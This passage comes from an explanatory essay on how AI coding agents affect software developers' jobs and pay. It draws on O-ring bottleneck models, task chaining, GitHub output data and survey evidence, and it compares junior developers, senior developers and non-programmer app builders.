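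If an O-ring model describes the job, partial automation can raise a worker's pay, and the usual exposure indices will overstate how many jobs disappear. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that researchers should measure where the bottlenecks are rather than average exposure.

The order of the work matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as performing unbroken chains of steps. A step that needs a person breaks the chain, and someone has to take over from the AI and then hand the work back. If the developer has to approve each access rule before the agent can write the next page, she benefits much less from the same 60% exposure than if she can check all the rules at the end. A small improvement in the AI can therefore have a large effect if it removes a step that breaks the chain.

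Evidence on developers fits the bottleneck story fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30%. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering something the team can answer for, and argue that AI has shortened only the execution. However, lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and agents are known for writing more than a job needs, so part of the difference may be padding.

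How many developers a company needs also depends on how much software people want. The hypothetical developer's output rose from 1 application a week to about 2.2. If clients want 2.2 times as many applications because each is cheaper, employment stays the same. If they want only 1.5 times as many, about a third of the developers lose their jobs or never get one. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that as developers became more productive, demand for software has historically grown enough to employ more of them. Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to grow that much in the long run, since businesses need time to come up with new products.

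The O-ring model suits payments and access rules, where one failure can ruin everything, better than a habit tracker, which is still useful with a clumsy page. It also predicts that jobs are protected only while a bottleneck exists. Anthropic points out that employment in such jobs might not react until AI reaches every task. The model therefore predicts stable employment among experienced developers until an agent can handle the last task. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, because they expect people to insist on human accountability whatever the models can do. Exposure scores can't test that prediction because it is about law and custom.

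### Juniors, seniors and people who never learned to program

A junior developer's week probably looks different from the one above. If beginners spend most of their time on interface code, CRUD and small fixes, and someone more senior decides the access rules, their jobs contain little of the work that becomes more valuable, so the protection described in the O-ring model doesn't apply to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the age gap in their data: AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate brings, while experienced workers also rely on knowledge they picked up on the job. In Anthropic's June survey, people in their first year of work put the share of their tasks that AI could do about ten percentage points higher than people with at least 15 years' experience did. More than a third of respondents put the chance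 of a junior colleague losing their job within a year above 60%.

If companies hire fewer juniors for several years, they will have fewer people who can spot a missing ownership check, just as that skill becomes more valuable. A single company has little reason to prevent this, because competitors may hire the people it pays to train.

The O-ring model predicts higher pay for senior developers, but the evidence so far is thin. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay trends between more and less exposed occupations at any age. But their data covered only base salaries, and software companies often reward experienced staff with bonuses and shares. Companies may also redesign the job, for example by having one specialist handle the access rules for ten projects. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that once firms can redesign jobs, exposure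 alone isn't enough to predict whether pay will rise or fall.

The clinic's owner is in a third position, because she now does work she would once have had to pay for. In the O-ring model, an agent that makes the rest of her site excellent does her little good if the quality of the access rules is 0.1.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who expect owners like her to end up building most software and demand for engineers to fall as a result. They point out that people made the same prediction about earlier programming languages such as COBOL and SQL, and that the need for judgement and accountability kept amateurs out more than difficult syntax did. The comparison isn't perfect, because COBOL never let anyone describe a booking site in plain English and have it working the same afternoon, and non-programmers are now publishing applications in large numbers.

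Many of those applications would never have existed if their owners had needed to hire a developer, so they don't all represent lost work, and some could create work. At her original pace, the invented developer would have taken 40 hours to build the clinic's whole site. If an agent builds it, the owner might pay her for only the six to 12 hours it takes to get the access rules right. She would then need about three to seven such clients to fill a week, and each would have to know that the rules need checking.
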